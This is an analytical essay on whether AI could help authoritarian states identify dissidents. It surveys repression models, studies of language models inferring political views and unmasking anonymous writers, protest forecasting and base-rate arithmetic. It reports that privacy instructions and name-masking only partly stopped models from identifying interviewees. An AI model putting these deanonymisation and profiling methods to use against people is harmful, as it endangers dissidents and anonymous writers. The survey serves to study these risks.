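*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) treats the government as a player that plans ahead, which Granovetter and Kuran do not. It models a contest between an authoritarian government and an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression, and the opposition simultaneously chooses how much effort, p, to put into mobilising people. The government stops the group from organising with probability S(r). If prevention fails,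 the opposition brings down the government with probability G(p), so the government falls with probability [1 − S(r)] × G(p). Effort takes resources, and better digital technology reduces the amount each side needs.

In this model, the government uses more preventive repression when it expects a more active opposition, whereas the opposition organises less when it expects more repression. Better technology always increases preventive repression, because it makes repression easier and gives the government reason to fear a better-equipped opposition. The opposition's effort can rise or fall, since organising becomes easier but more likely to fail.

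Dragu and Lupu give a simple version in which S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and the costs of effort are r²/2t and p²/2t, where t is the level of technology. Their formulas give these results:

| Technology (t) | Chance of stopping the group early | Opposition's effort | Chance that the regime falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 0.43 | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.40 | 8% |
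| 3 | 90% | 0.30 | 3% |

When t is low, better technology puts the regime in more danger. Above about 0.58, it makes the regime safer, even though the opposition's effort keeps rising until t reaches 1. The units are arbitrary, so nobody can use the table to tell which side of the turning point a real country is on.

Some technology may help only the opposition or only the government. If it only makes organising easier, the government still responds with more preventive repression, although it would prefer to block the technology. If it only makes control easier, the regime becomes steadily safer, and in the simple version of the model its chance of falling drops from 25% at t = 1 to about 6% at t = 3. Dragu and Lupu suggest face recognition as an example of control technology. Software that ranks everyone's posts by political risk seems similar, because an opposition group would have little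 use for it. But language models can also help activists write, translate and plan, so the version in which technology helps both sides probably fits AI as a whole.

If Dragu and Lupu are right, organised movements such as Poland's Solidarity should become rarer as technology improves. Anyone who studied only the movements that managed to organise would then overestimate the opposition's chances.

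These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Dragu and Lupu assume that more preventive effort always makes prevention more likely to succeed, and that the opposition always responds to more repression by doing less. A wave of mistaken arrests that created new opponents would break both assumptions. In their model, technology reduces the resources that prevention takes, but they do not separately consider whether it helps the government find the right people. The opposition is also a single group that already exists, so the government does not have to work out who might join it, which would be the hardest part of dealing with people like Tomas. The order of moves matters less, since the results also hold when the opposition sees the government's choice imperfectly before making its own.

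A real government also has to rely on its security officers. Dragu and Przeworski model a ruler who delegates prevention to agents with their own interests. The agents can benefit through "politics", using their influence to take some of what the ruler gains from power, or through "corruption", making money in ways that do not reduce the ruler's gains. In the model, both the ruler and the agents do better when only politics is possible, and the ruler is more likely to survive. Corruption harms the regime because it distorts the agents' incentives to prevent threats.

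This result is about incentives rather than technology, but it suggests a limit on what software could do. A ruler might use an automated ranking to check on officers, or to manage with fewer of them. However, a more accurate ranking would not stop an officer from taking a bribe to remove a name from the list, or from adding a business rival to it.

Some rulers allow protest even though they have security forces that could prevent it. In the model in *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019), rulers who can fully repress political action do so, while rulers with more moderate capacity may allow open contestation. If AI gave one of these weaker rulers the capacity to repress fully, people could lose freedoms they had only because the state was too weak to take them away.

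### The ruler's information problem

The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, which leaves him unsure how much support he has. Wintrobe (2001) calls this insecurity the "Dictator's Dilemma". In late 1989, Romania's communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, addressed a crowd in central Bucharest, apparently expecting support. Film of the event shows his shock when the crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

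*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, but neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see a public signal, such as the mood at a rally. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces, and the opposition sees his decision before deciding whether to challenge him. He loses power only if he is unpopular, has not mobilised and faces a challenge. Repression makes mobilising cheaper, since the forces are already on the payroll, but makes the signal less reliable.

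Suppose that before a rally both sides think there is a 30% chance that the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always gets cheers. If people are not very afraid, and an unpopular ruler gets cheers only 20% of the time, cheers raise the estimate to 68%. If fear produces cheers for an unpopular ruler 90% of the time, they raise it only to 32%. In general, the estimate after cheers is p/(p + (1 − p)q), where p is the initial estimate and q is the chance that an unpopular ruler gets cheers.

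When repression is mild, the cheers are convincing enough to deter a challenge, and the ruler has no need to mobilise. When it is severe, nobody trusts the cheers, but mobilising is so easy that he does it anyway. A ruler who starts out likely to be unpopular is in most danger between these extremes, where he may trust the cheers enough not to mobilise while the opposition doubts them enough to challenge him. A very repressive ruler can therefore survive without knowing what people think, although he will use force when there may be no threat. Partly free elections can ease this problem, because the opposition will believe a victory if the ruler does not rig the result too often.

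Surveillance systems have the same difficulty. Suppose that 40% of people oppose the government and half of them hide their views, so that a system finds opposition in 20% of accounts. Arrests then increase opposition to 60%, but two-thirds of opponents now hide their views, so the system still finds 20%. An analyst could correct the figure only by knowing how many people were hiding their views.

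The political scientist Martin Dimitrov has studied how communist governments tried to learn what people thought, including by encouraging citizens to send in complaints. People have a reason to be honest in a complaint because they want the problem fixed. Tomas's posts about the school heating are similar, and if the government punished him for them, it would probably hear less about broken boilers.

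### Private messages and searches

The usual reply is that people cannot hide everything. Somebody may praise the governor in public, but complain about him in a message to a sister and search for a banned newspaper at night. Kuran told Yascha Mounk in an interview that people do not like falsifying their preferences, so they have a reason to be honest somewhere. Dragu and Lupu also think technology may help rulers find out what people believe. Listening to everyone's landline calls would have cost too much, but on a centralised, searchable network a government can gauge discontent and still block posts that might lead to collective action. They suggest that China may have managed this, at least for a time.

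Gehlbach and colleagues instead assume that people in a repressive country may censor themselves even in private conversations with old acquaintances. Which assumption is better probably depends on what people know about surveillance. Private messages are informative as long as people think they are private. Once the police confront somebody with one, that person's friends will be more careful. A government that only wants to measure discontent can keep reading messages secretly, but every arrest based on a private message makes later messages less useful.

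Private data should also be better for measuring general discontent than for choosing individuals. Some errors cancel out in an average over a million people, but each error on a list of names affects somebody. Even a perfect account of Tomas's private opinions would not show what he would do if he saw 40 colleagues in the street, because he may never have written about it and may not know himself.

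Even so, reading private messages could give a ruler an important advantage. In Kuran's examples, revolution surprised both rulers and their opponents, and in Gehlbach and colleagues' game, neither side knows more than the other. A ruler who could read what citizens told only their friends might learn that opposition was widespread while each opponent still felt alone. He could then make concessions or arrests before anyone else noticed how weak he was. If he learned instead that he was popular, he could avoid the expense of a show of force. This would work only if his officials were willing to bring him bad news.

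### Backlash

An arrest also affects the people who remain free. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, suppose that detaining the person with threshold 1 makes the others so angry that each needs one fewer companion. Their thresholds become 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 98, and all 99 protest. If the arrest instead frightens everyone, including the person who would have started, and each needs one more companion, nobody protests. The police detained the same person in both cases, so the outcome depended on how the others reacted as well as on whom the police identified.

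Fear can also stop a movement without the state identifying anyone. No single arrest stops the paired crowd, but if general repression raises everyone's threshold by two, except for the two people who start, those two will protest alone. The political scientist Jessica Sun models the use of indiscriminate repression to deter mobilisation, in work summarised on the Journal of Politics blog.

Mistaken arrests could deter people from joining a movement or push them towards it. If people think the police arrest only organisers, they may feel safe as long as they stay at home. If the police detain a neighbour over a joke, some may decide that any remark is dangerous, and others that keeping quiet no longer protects them. A government can reduce the risk of anger by acting less visibly, for example by blocking a promotion or refusing a passport, but a punishment will not deter people who do not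 know about it.

### What researchers would have to measure

Applying Granovetter's model to a real town would require knowing how many people have thresholds near zero and whose behaviour they watch. Surveys could estimate how large a protest would have to be before each person joined, but frightened people have good reason to lie. Small errors in these estimates could also reverse the forecast, as they would for a crowd near the critical spread of 12.2.

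In Dragu and Lupu's model, the most important unknown for early identification is how much S(r), the chance of stopping a movement, rises when a government reads more. A language model can make a list of suspects cheaper to produce, but S(r) also depends on whether the right people are on the list and what officers do with it. Testing how accurately a language model infers people's views doesn't measure S(r). Researchers would also need to know how much the same technology reduces the opposition's costs, because the effect on the regime's survival can depend on both S(r) and those costs.

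The information problem depends on what share of opponents pretend to support the government and how quickly that share grows after arrests. For backlash, researchers need to know how far and in which direction an arrest moves other people's thresholds.

Preventive repression makes these quantities harder to estimate from past events. *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016) used rainfall in African provinces and US states to help separate the effect of dissent on repression from the effect of repression on dissent. In states that repressed preventively, dissent had no significant effect on how much repression followed. Those governments may already have prevented the protests they feared most, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that they tolerated dissent. Andirin and colleagues show in a model that preventive repression also makes protest less predictable. If police block most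 of the protests they see coming, a forecasting system trained on the protests that took place will learn mainly from the ones police missed.

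## Controlled tests of inferring views and identity from text

Researchers can check judgements about people more easily in controlled tests, where they already know the answers, than in police files, which rarely show whether an officer judged a suspect correctly. They have tested language models on political inference and identity linkage, two of the steps a state would need to target Tomas.

### From Facebook likes to language models

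*What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a systematic review, describes how marketers and computer forensic investigators were inferring people's traits from online activity long before chatbots existed. In the best-known early test, in 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues used the Facebook "likes" of more than 58,000 people. According to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, they could predict sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes in more than 80% of cases. Their predictions of personality were weaker. Such methods need a large group of people whose traits the researchers already know, so that a statistical model can learn which likes go with which traits.

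Language models largely removed that requirement, because they pick up many such associations from their general training. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues had several models infer personal details from real Reddit users' comments. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times faster. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) lists the details tested on 520 profiles: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, birthplace and income. The list does not include political views. The correct answers also came from people who had read and labelled the profiles, so the high scores mostly mean that the models infer these details about as well as a careful human reader.

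### Guessing a party from other subjects

Lee and colleagues directly tested the inference of political views from text in March 2026, using two groups of Americans. The first was 3,511 users of the debating site Debate.org who had named a party on their profiles (1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats). Users filed each debate under one of 23 categories, so the researchers could separate political arguments from those about religion, science or music.

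The second group was 1,992 Reddit users. Reddit profiles do not show a party, so the researchers labelled people by where they posted. Commenters in the forum r/Conservative counted as Republicans and those in r/democrats as Democrats, unless other members had voted their comments down on average. The researchers then collected up to 100 recent comments from each person across the site and discarded any from those two forums. To check the labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the partisan forums and guessed each writer's side, and they were right 85% of the time on average.

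GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, had to label each text "Republican" or "Democratic", with no "neither" option, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Each text was one person's side of a debate or, on Reddit, all of one person's comments in one forum. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for each party, averaged across the two parties. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

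On single texts of all kinds, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. These are poor scores for judging an individual. On non-political Debate.org texts, GPT-4o did no better than a simple statistical classifier that the researchers had trained on the same site, so its main advantage there was that nobody had to train it. Its scores improved when the researchers combined several texts by the same person:

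| What GPT-4o read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One non-political text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| A person's non-political texts, combined | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| The same, after stricter removal of political content | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| A person's political texts, combined | 0.750 | 0.829 |

The study is alarming because the score of 0.799 on "non-political" texts nearly matches the score on openly political writing, but the "non-political" category was loose. GPT-4o had sorted the Reddit forums by their descriptions, and it classed MarchAgainstNazis, Anarcho_Capitalism and climateskeptics as non-political. When the researchers used a separate classifier to remove texts that looked political, the score fell to 0.722, which is probably a fairer estimate of what everyday conversation reveals. Llama, which is small enough for a government to run on its own computers, scored 0.745 on the same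 filtered texts.

Some subjects revealed much more than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 on arguments about religion, almost as high as on politics. It scored 0.698 on science and 0.687 on health. Sports, music, fashion and films revealed less. In general, a subject revealed more if people discussed it in language similar to that of politics, or if the same users also took part in political debates. The ranking of subjects was similar for both models and on both sites, so it probably reflects how Americans talk rather than a quirk of GPT-4o.

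The researchers also looked at which words appeared in the texts that GPT-4o classified most confidently. These included "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" but not "car" or "penny". Democrats and Republicans used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so counting those words would not have separated the parties, and GPT-4o must have used the surrounding text. For the same reason, an official could probably learn very little from Tomas's posts about gearboxes and rather more from his posts about the school heating.

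### How weak guesses add up

Suppose a model is right about a person's party 60% of the time from one text. If it reads three texts, the chance that all three guesses are right is 0.6³, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For an odd number of texts n, with accuracy p on each, the formula is:

P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

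Here k is the number of correct guesses and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts out of n. The majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 texts, 83% with 21, and 98% with 101. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces this result to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785 in a study of group decisions.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but errors on texts by one person usually aren't. If a Democrat hunts, goes to church and drives a pickup truck, a model may misread their posts on all three subjects for much the same reason. More such posts would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

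Suppose instead that the model gets 70% of texts right for three-quarters of people, but only 30% right for the other quarter, who do not fit the stereotype. Its average accuracy on a single text is still 60%, but with 21 texts per person, the majority verdict is right for only 74% of people instead of 83%. More text could not raise that above 75%.

Lee and colleagues' results look more like this second case. On the strictly filtered Reddit texts, GPT-4o scored 0.578 on single texts and 0.613 when the researchers took the majority for each person. People in the Reddit group had about 20 non-political texts each before filtering, so independent guesses would have raised the score to roughly 0.75. Llama's score fell from 0.528 to 0.502. The five researchers who checked the labels also show the effect. If their errors had been independent, a majority of five people who were each right 85% of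 the time would have been right 97% of the time, but theirs was right 92% of the time. They checked only 50 comments, so that difference amounts to only two or three comments.

Most of the improvement came from ignoring low-confidence guesses. The researchers got 0.799, and 0.722 on the filtered texts, by keeping only the texts on which GPT-4o reported its highest confidence for that person and taking the majority guess among those. On Reddit this left an average of 2.4 non-political texts out of 21. It worked because more confident answers scored higher, from around 0.5 for the least confident to above 0.8 for the most confident. The classification therefore depended mostly on a few revealing posts, and somebody who never writes one would be much harder to classify, however much they write.

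An agency trying to improve its guesses about Tomas would probably gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as whom he phones, than from another year of his forum posts, because the errors in phone records are less likely to match those in his posts.

### Putting a name to an account

The Hacker News agent described earlier searched the open web, which made it hard to tell how much of its success came from the model and how much from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore also tested systems that had to match profiles against a fixed pool of candidates. In their best result, published in February 2026, a system found 68% of the true matches (recall), and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct (precision). The best older method found almost nobody at that level of precision.

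In the most realistic of these tests, the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts of about 89,000 Hacker News users, then tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among them. The system found about 55% of them at 90% precision and 45% at 99% precision. A well-known earlier method, which had matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to public IMDb profiles, found 0.1% when the researchers adapted it to this task. The new system's success rate fell slowly as the pool grew. It found 68% among 1,000 candidates, and the researchers estimate from the trend that it would find about 45% among a million.

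How much people had written about themselves mattered far more. In another test, the system used only opinions of films to match 9,781 Reddit users' comments in a general film forum with their comments in specialist film forums. It matched 8.5% of the users at 90% precision. The share was 3% for people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. A third test split Reddit users' histories into two halves, a year apart. Using everything people had written, the system still matched about a third of them at 99% precision.

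Like the agent test, these tests probably overstate how many people a system would find in practice. Two halves of one account, for instance, resemble each other more than a public account resembles a secret one. The researchers accept this but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real accounts, because a well-calibrated system should not guess on weaker evidence there.

The researchers estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match in the pool, the system would still find 9% of those matches, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct. That would require no more than about one false match for every million accounts without a true one. The researchers tested only 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure an error rate that low, so this estimate needs more caution than their other results.

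People who had actually been promised some anonymity were harder to identify. Anthropic has published interviews with scientists about their use of AI, with identifying details partly removed. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It named 11, and the researchers manually judged nine of those names to be correct. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews in the collection, most of them with non-scientists, and could verify only 43 matches (3.4%).

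Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure who the interviewees were, so Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had shared a lot about themselves online. The five best set-ups identified 47% to 48% of these people. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. The rate for the real interviews was only 3.4%, partly because real cases are hard to verify, but probably also because most people have published little about themselves.

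Safeguards gave only partial protection. When Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had already identified, at least one model could still identify 85% of those interviews. Instructing the models to protect privacy cut their accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had found it during its search, so anyone with access to the search records could have read it.

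### Recognising a writer from one text

The newest models can sometimes name a writer without searching for anything. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single piece of writing, with no web access, no list of candidates and no other samples. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, gave the correct username for 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 17%.

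Fable 5.2 also correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Nobody had ever published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers and had to identify people from their other writing.

The model identified writers more often when it had probably seen more of their writing in training. It named the writer of 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in a forum over the previous year, 13% of those by people with 1 to 50 posts, and 2% of those by people with none. Its success rate was highest in a forum for C++ programmers, at 79%, and was only 13% in one about anthropology. More computing time helped with writers who were slightly familiar to the model, but hardly at all with unfamiliar ones.

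When Fable 5.2 reported a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, so an investigator could discard the less confident answers and keep a smaller, fairly reliable set. Having another AI model rewrite the text gave only partial protection, reducing Opus 5.5's success rate on Reddit comments from 17% to 10%.

Models may now be able to identify anonymous writers more accurately than a skilled investigator, as well as more cheaply. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) compared models with human researchers at identifying who wrote anonymous scientific text. The models' first guess was right 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the humans.

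These methods would not necessarily identify Tomas. He has posted for a year on a small local forum, and a model trained mostly on large international websites may never have seen his writing. Even if a model found his username, a government would still need his legal name, though it can often get that by asking the website. The people most exposed are journalists, academics, prominent activists and others who already write a lot in public and then try to publish something anonymously. A state might be able to identify ordinary people too by training a model on its own country's forums, but there seems to be no public test of that.

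### From American partisans to dissidents

Lee and colleagues used models from 2024, and it is unclear how much better a newer one would do. Models can usually identify political views that people state openly. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, another open-weight model, was right 98% of the time when sorting paired statements into left and right, and 84.5% of the time on statements drawn from a survey of Harris and Trump supporters. The low scores on everyday conversation are therefore probably due more to how little political information it contains than to the model's ability to understand it. A better model may catch fainter clues, but it cannot infer a political opinion from a comment about a gearbox that contains no clues to one.

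Evidence from outside the United States is thin. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) covers members of parliament, whose job is to take public positions. No published test seems to have examined whether a model can tell if ordinary citizens support or oppose an authoritarian government from what they write about other subjects. Such a test would be hard to run because researchers would need to know what people really thought of a government that punishes its critics, and a leak of the answers could put those people in prison.

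American results may not transfer to such a country. Taylor Swift and Tesla are useful clues because American parties have become associated with tastes in music and cars. Where opposition follows religion or ethnicity, a model might find equally good clues, but it would mostly detect membership of the group. A Tibetan or Uyghur who did not oppose the Chinese government could get the same score as one who did. Where opponents and supporters live in the same blocks of flats and watch the same football, there may be few clues of any kind.

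Lee and colleagues also made the task easier by testing only Republicans and Democrats, in equal numbers, and the Reddit group had cared enough to comment in a party's forum. Most people in Tomas's town may have no settled view of the regime. A model that must choose between "loyal" and "hostile" would still label each of them one or the other, adding to the false positives that a low base rate already causes.

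The Americans in these tests had little reason to disguise their views. Debate.org users had displayed their party on their profiles. In a country where people publicly profess views they don't hold, a model might learn to recognise people who are bad at hiding their real opinions.

The test also did not measure any intention to act. Lee and colleagues checked the models' answers against party labels, which would have been the same for a Republican who attended every rally and one who had never voted. They did not look at what anyone went on to do.

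## Predicting who will act, and the arithmetic of rare events

A government that wants to act before a protest might try to forecast whether unrest will break out in a given place, whether a particular person's opinions will change, or whether that person will organise others. Researchers have made the most progress in forecasting unrest, but the police would learn very little about Tomas from those forecasts.

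### Forecasting unrest

The most thoroughly checked system is EMBERS, which the American intelligence research agency IARPA funded. From November 2012 it emailed forecasts of protests in ten Latin American countries. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes how the software used news, blogs, tweets, Facebook event pages, exchange rates and other public data to send about 40 warnings a day. Each warning gave a date, a city, a reason and the sort of people who would protest, such as teachers or farmers. A separate organisation, MITRE, compared the warnings with the protests that newspapers later reported, so the researchers could not adjust a forecast after the event.

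*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that by the third year, 87% of warnings matched a protest (precision) and 79% of protests had a warning (recall). On average, a warning came almost ten days before the newspaper report. But these countries had hundreds of protests a month, and under the basic scoring rules a warning could match any protest in the same country within a week of the predicted date. A warning that named the wrong city got a lower quality score but could still count as a match. In 2013, a simple model that assumed protests would continue at their recent rate got about half as many warnings completely right as EMBERS did.

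EMBERS did best when somebody had already announced the protest. Millions joined Brazil's protests of June 2013, which began over a rise in bus fares. About 68% of the warnings in that period came from a part of the software that searched for calls to protest and identified the date and place. EMBERS forecast the growth of the protests but missed their start. Muthiah and colleagues say that in such cases analysts may know about the underlying anger but still have to work out which incident will set it off. This is a serious limitation for early identification, because people who are announcing a march have already organised.

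Later systems have the same strengths and weaknesses. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari (2022), in *When the Levee Breaks*, forecast which countries would have a major conflict in a given year. Given a random case with a conflict and a random case without one, their model rated the first as riskier 97.8% of the time for armed conflicts and 82.9% for unarmed ones, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better than Kuran's theory of sudden revolutions might suggest, but a forecast for a whole country and year gives the police little to act on.

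In *Listening to the Digital Pulse of Dissent*, Oswald (2026) predicted monthly protests in 93 autocracies from edits to Wikipedia pages on subjects such as women's rights and censorship. Adding the edits to data on past protests often improved the forecasts. Oswald notes that forecasting protests is still less common than forecasting armed conflict.

Forecasts for a single day are less accurate, at least before a movement starts. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026), in *From Seasonality to Semantics*, used Bolivian news headlines to predict whether protesters would block a main road the next day. Roadblocks occurred on about four days in ten, and the system rated a day with a roadblock as riskier than a day without one 67.7% of the time. Once an uprising has begun, each day resembles the one before. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution*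 (2025), a study of the 2024 uprising, reports a model that explained nearly 65% of the variation in the next day's protest activity.

Language models can add a little to such forecasts even when their own forecasts are poor. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 4,974 questions about future events, most of them from prediction markets and forecasting crowds. The best model's error was about 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the two gave an error about 3% lower than that of the existing forecasts alone. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not search the web, so stronger systems would probably contribute more.

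A government could use such forecasts to decide where to send riot police or when to watch people more closely. Muthiah and colleagues accept that non-democratic governments may abuse them, but also suggest that better information about what citizens want could persuade some rulers to negotiate.

### Forecasting a change of opinion

Forecasts of one person's opinions are hard to test, partly because people's answers vary even when their views have not changed. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared real survey respondents with imitations produced by language models. When asked the same question ten days apart, real people switched sides in 8.1% of cases. Imitations built with existing methods and the model Qwen switched in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, so an analyst would have seen many changes of opinion that never happened. The study's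 own method lowered the rate to 7.4% with Qwen and to 0.4% with another model, Gemma. An official who used such a simulation to forecast Tomas's opinions could therefore get a different answer by changing the software.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested imitations of particular people, built from detailed information about them. The imitations' answers correlated only modestly with the real people's, about as strongly as height does with intelligence. An earlier study reported a much higher correlation, but it compared answers across many questions for each person. An imitation can do well on that measure by giving popular answers. To pick Tomas out from his neighbours, a government would need to know how his answers differ from theirs.

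Other researchers have set language models narrower tasks. *Change My View?* (2026) had models estimate whether someone who had posted an opinion online would change it after reading a reply. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) concerns the harder task of predicting which side a Hacker News user will take in a new discussion from the sides they took in earlier ones. Neither paper covers the slow change in opinion that would matter most to a secret police force. There seems to be no public test of whether a model can tell which of the people now complaining about heating will oppose the government a year later.

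### Chicago's list

There also seems to be no published trial of forecasting who will organise a protest. The closest example that researchers have properly evaluated is a police list of people at risk from gun violence. In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department put 426 people on its Strategic Subjects List. The Illinois Institute of Technology had calculated their risk of being killed by counting the homicide victims among people previously arrested with them, and among those people's own fellow arrestees. The department reviewed the scores, chose the names and let the commanders of its 22 districts decide what to do about the people listed.

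Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016, *Predictions put into practice*) studied what happened over the following year. The department had not followed the scores strictly, so some people with high scores were not on the list. The researchers used these people and others with links to homicide victims as a comparison group, giving more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, arrest record and previous police contact. They also checked whether homicides fell across the city.

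Three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were on the list, so its recall was 0.7%. Its precision was also 0.7%, because three of the 426 people on it were killed. But people on the list were about 230 times as likely to be killed as residents with no criminal record. A model can identify people whose risk is far above average even when the predicted event doesn't happen to more than 99% of them.

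Being on the list made no measurable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, and homicides across the city continued their earlier decline. Listed people were 39% more likely to have some contact with the police, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The second figure is uncertain because it is based on only nine arrests of listed people. The police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers used the list, a forecast of who might be killed, to look for possible suspects.

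This was a crude first version. The institute later said that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved list had been involved in gun violence within 18 months, a much broader outcome than being killed. The commanders also had almost no guidance, and in more than two-thirds of the management presentations the researchers observed, nobody mentioned the list. The trial therefore doesn't show that a determined police force would have failed.

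Predicting who will organise protests would probably be harder in at least one respect. Chicago had years of arrest and homicide records to learn from, but a government that has prevented most protests has few known organisers to use as examples.

### Searching for 1,000 people among 10 million

Suppose a country has 10 million adults, 1,000 of whom will organise a protest in the coming year, and a test correctly flags 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The test would flag 900 organisers and 99,990 other people, so only 0.9% of the people flagged would be organisers. No published test of political forecasting comes close to the 90% and 1% rates assumed here.

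In general, if b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the share of other people whom the test wrongly flags:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

With b = 0.0001, r = 0.9 and f = 0.01, this gives about 0.009. The result is low because the 1% error rate applies to almost 10,000 times as many people as the 90% recall does.

Testing the flagged people again can remove many of the false positives. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's errors, it flags 810 of the 900 organisers and only about 1,000 of the other 99,990 people, which raises precision to 45%. A third such test would raise it to nearly 99%.

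| Tests a person must fail | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Two, with independent errors | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Three, with independent errors | 729 | 10 | 99% |
| Two, if a fifth of the wrong flags always recur | 810 | 20,800 | 3.7% |

The last row is more realistic because, as with repeated guesses about one person's party, both tests often go wrong for the same reason. If the police have linked the wrong man to Tomas's account, every later test will examine the wrong man. Two models may also have been trained on the same police files, and so have the same biases against religious minorities or former prisoners.

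Suppose such causes account for a fifth of the 99,990 wrong flags, or about 20,000 people. Every later test will flag these people again, so even if the later tests never missed an organiser, precision could not rise above about 4%, however many tests the government ran.

Some predictions would be wrong even with perfect information about people's present lives, because whether someone organises a strike may depend on a later chance event, such as being at the depot when a manager hits an apprentice.

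Cheap machine reading still makes repeated testing much more practical. If an officer needed a week to look into each of the 100,890 flagged people, it would take about 2,200 officers a year to investigate them all. The Hacker News agent cost $1 to $4 a profile, so at that price a second check on everyone flagged would cost about $100,000 to $400,000. If that check left 1,810 names, about 40 officers could investigate them all in a year. The second check would add little, though, unless it drew on different evidence, such as phone or travel records.

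Repeated screening can also increase the number of people the government acts against. Suppose it screens everyone each month and acts against anyone it ever flags. If the errors are independent from month to month, it will wrongly flag about 11% of the population, or 1.1 million people, within a year. To make its list more accurate, it would have to act only against people it flags repeatedly.

A government can also test only a smaller group that is more likely to include organisers. China's police have long done something similar with their lists of key individuals. If half of the future organisers are among 100,000 people who have already petitioned the authorities, the same single test would flag 450 organisers and 995 others in that group, for a precision of 31%. But the police would miss all 500 organisers outside the group.

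### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that such errors present authoritarian governments with what they call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A government that sets a low decision threshold catches more real opponents but also punishes many harmless people, some of whom may turn against it. Setting a high threshold angers fewer people but gives real opponents time to organise. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to tighten controls around sensitive dates and then loosen them abruptly after a backlash, a cycle they call "threshold whiplash".

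The main example is China's "zero-Covid" policy. For nearly three years local officials enforced strict lockdowns, and phone apps gave people a green, yellow or red health code. A red code could stop someone from travelling or even leaving home, and people who received one by mistake often had no workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned rural bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings.

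That November, people in several cities protested against the lockdowns, and some also made political demands. Many held up blank sheets of paper, expressing dissent without writing anything the authorities had forbidden, and the demonstrations became known as the "White Paper protests". On 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the rules. It also punished some participants and tried to suppress the memory of the protests.

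These events show that a government can have extensive data about individuals and still face a sudden mass protest. They are weaker evidence about the errors of a system that looks for dissidents. The health codes were meant to identify people who might spread a virus, and a lockdown confined people regardless of their politics. The officials in Henan apparently knew whom they wanted to stop, so that was deliberate abuse rather than a false positive. Anastasopoulos and Lian also mention economic and administrative strain, which might have ended the policy anyway. In Granovetter's model, the lockdowns probably lowered many people's thresholds at once, which arresting a few thousand suspected organisers might not have done.

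A government can sometimes survive failing to identify its opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves describe how Iran's cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The regime survived by killing protesters, possibly more than 30,000. A ruler who can rely on soldiers to shoot protesters has less need for accurate forecasts.

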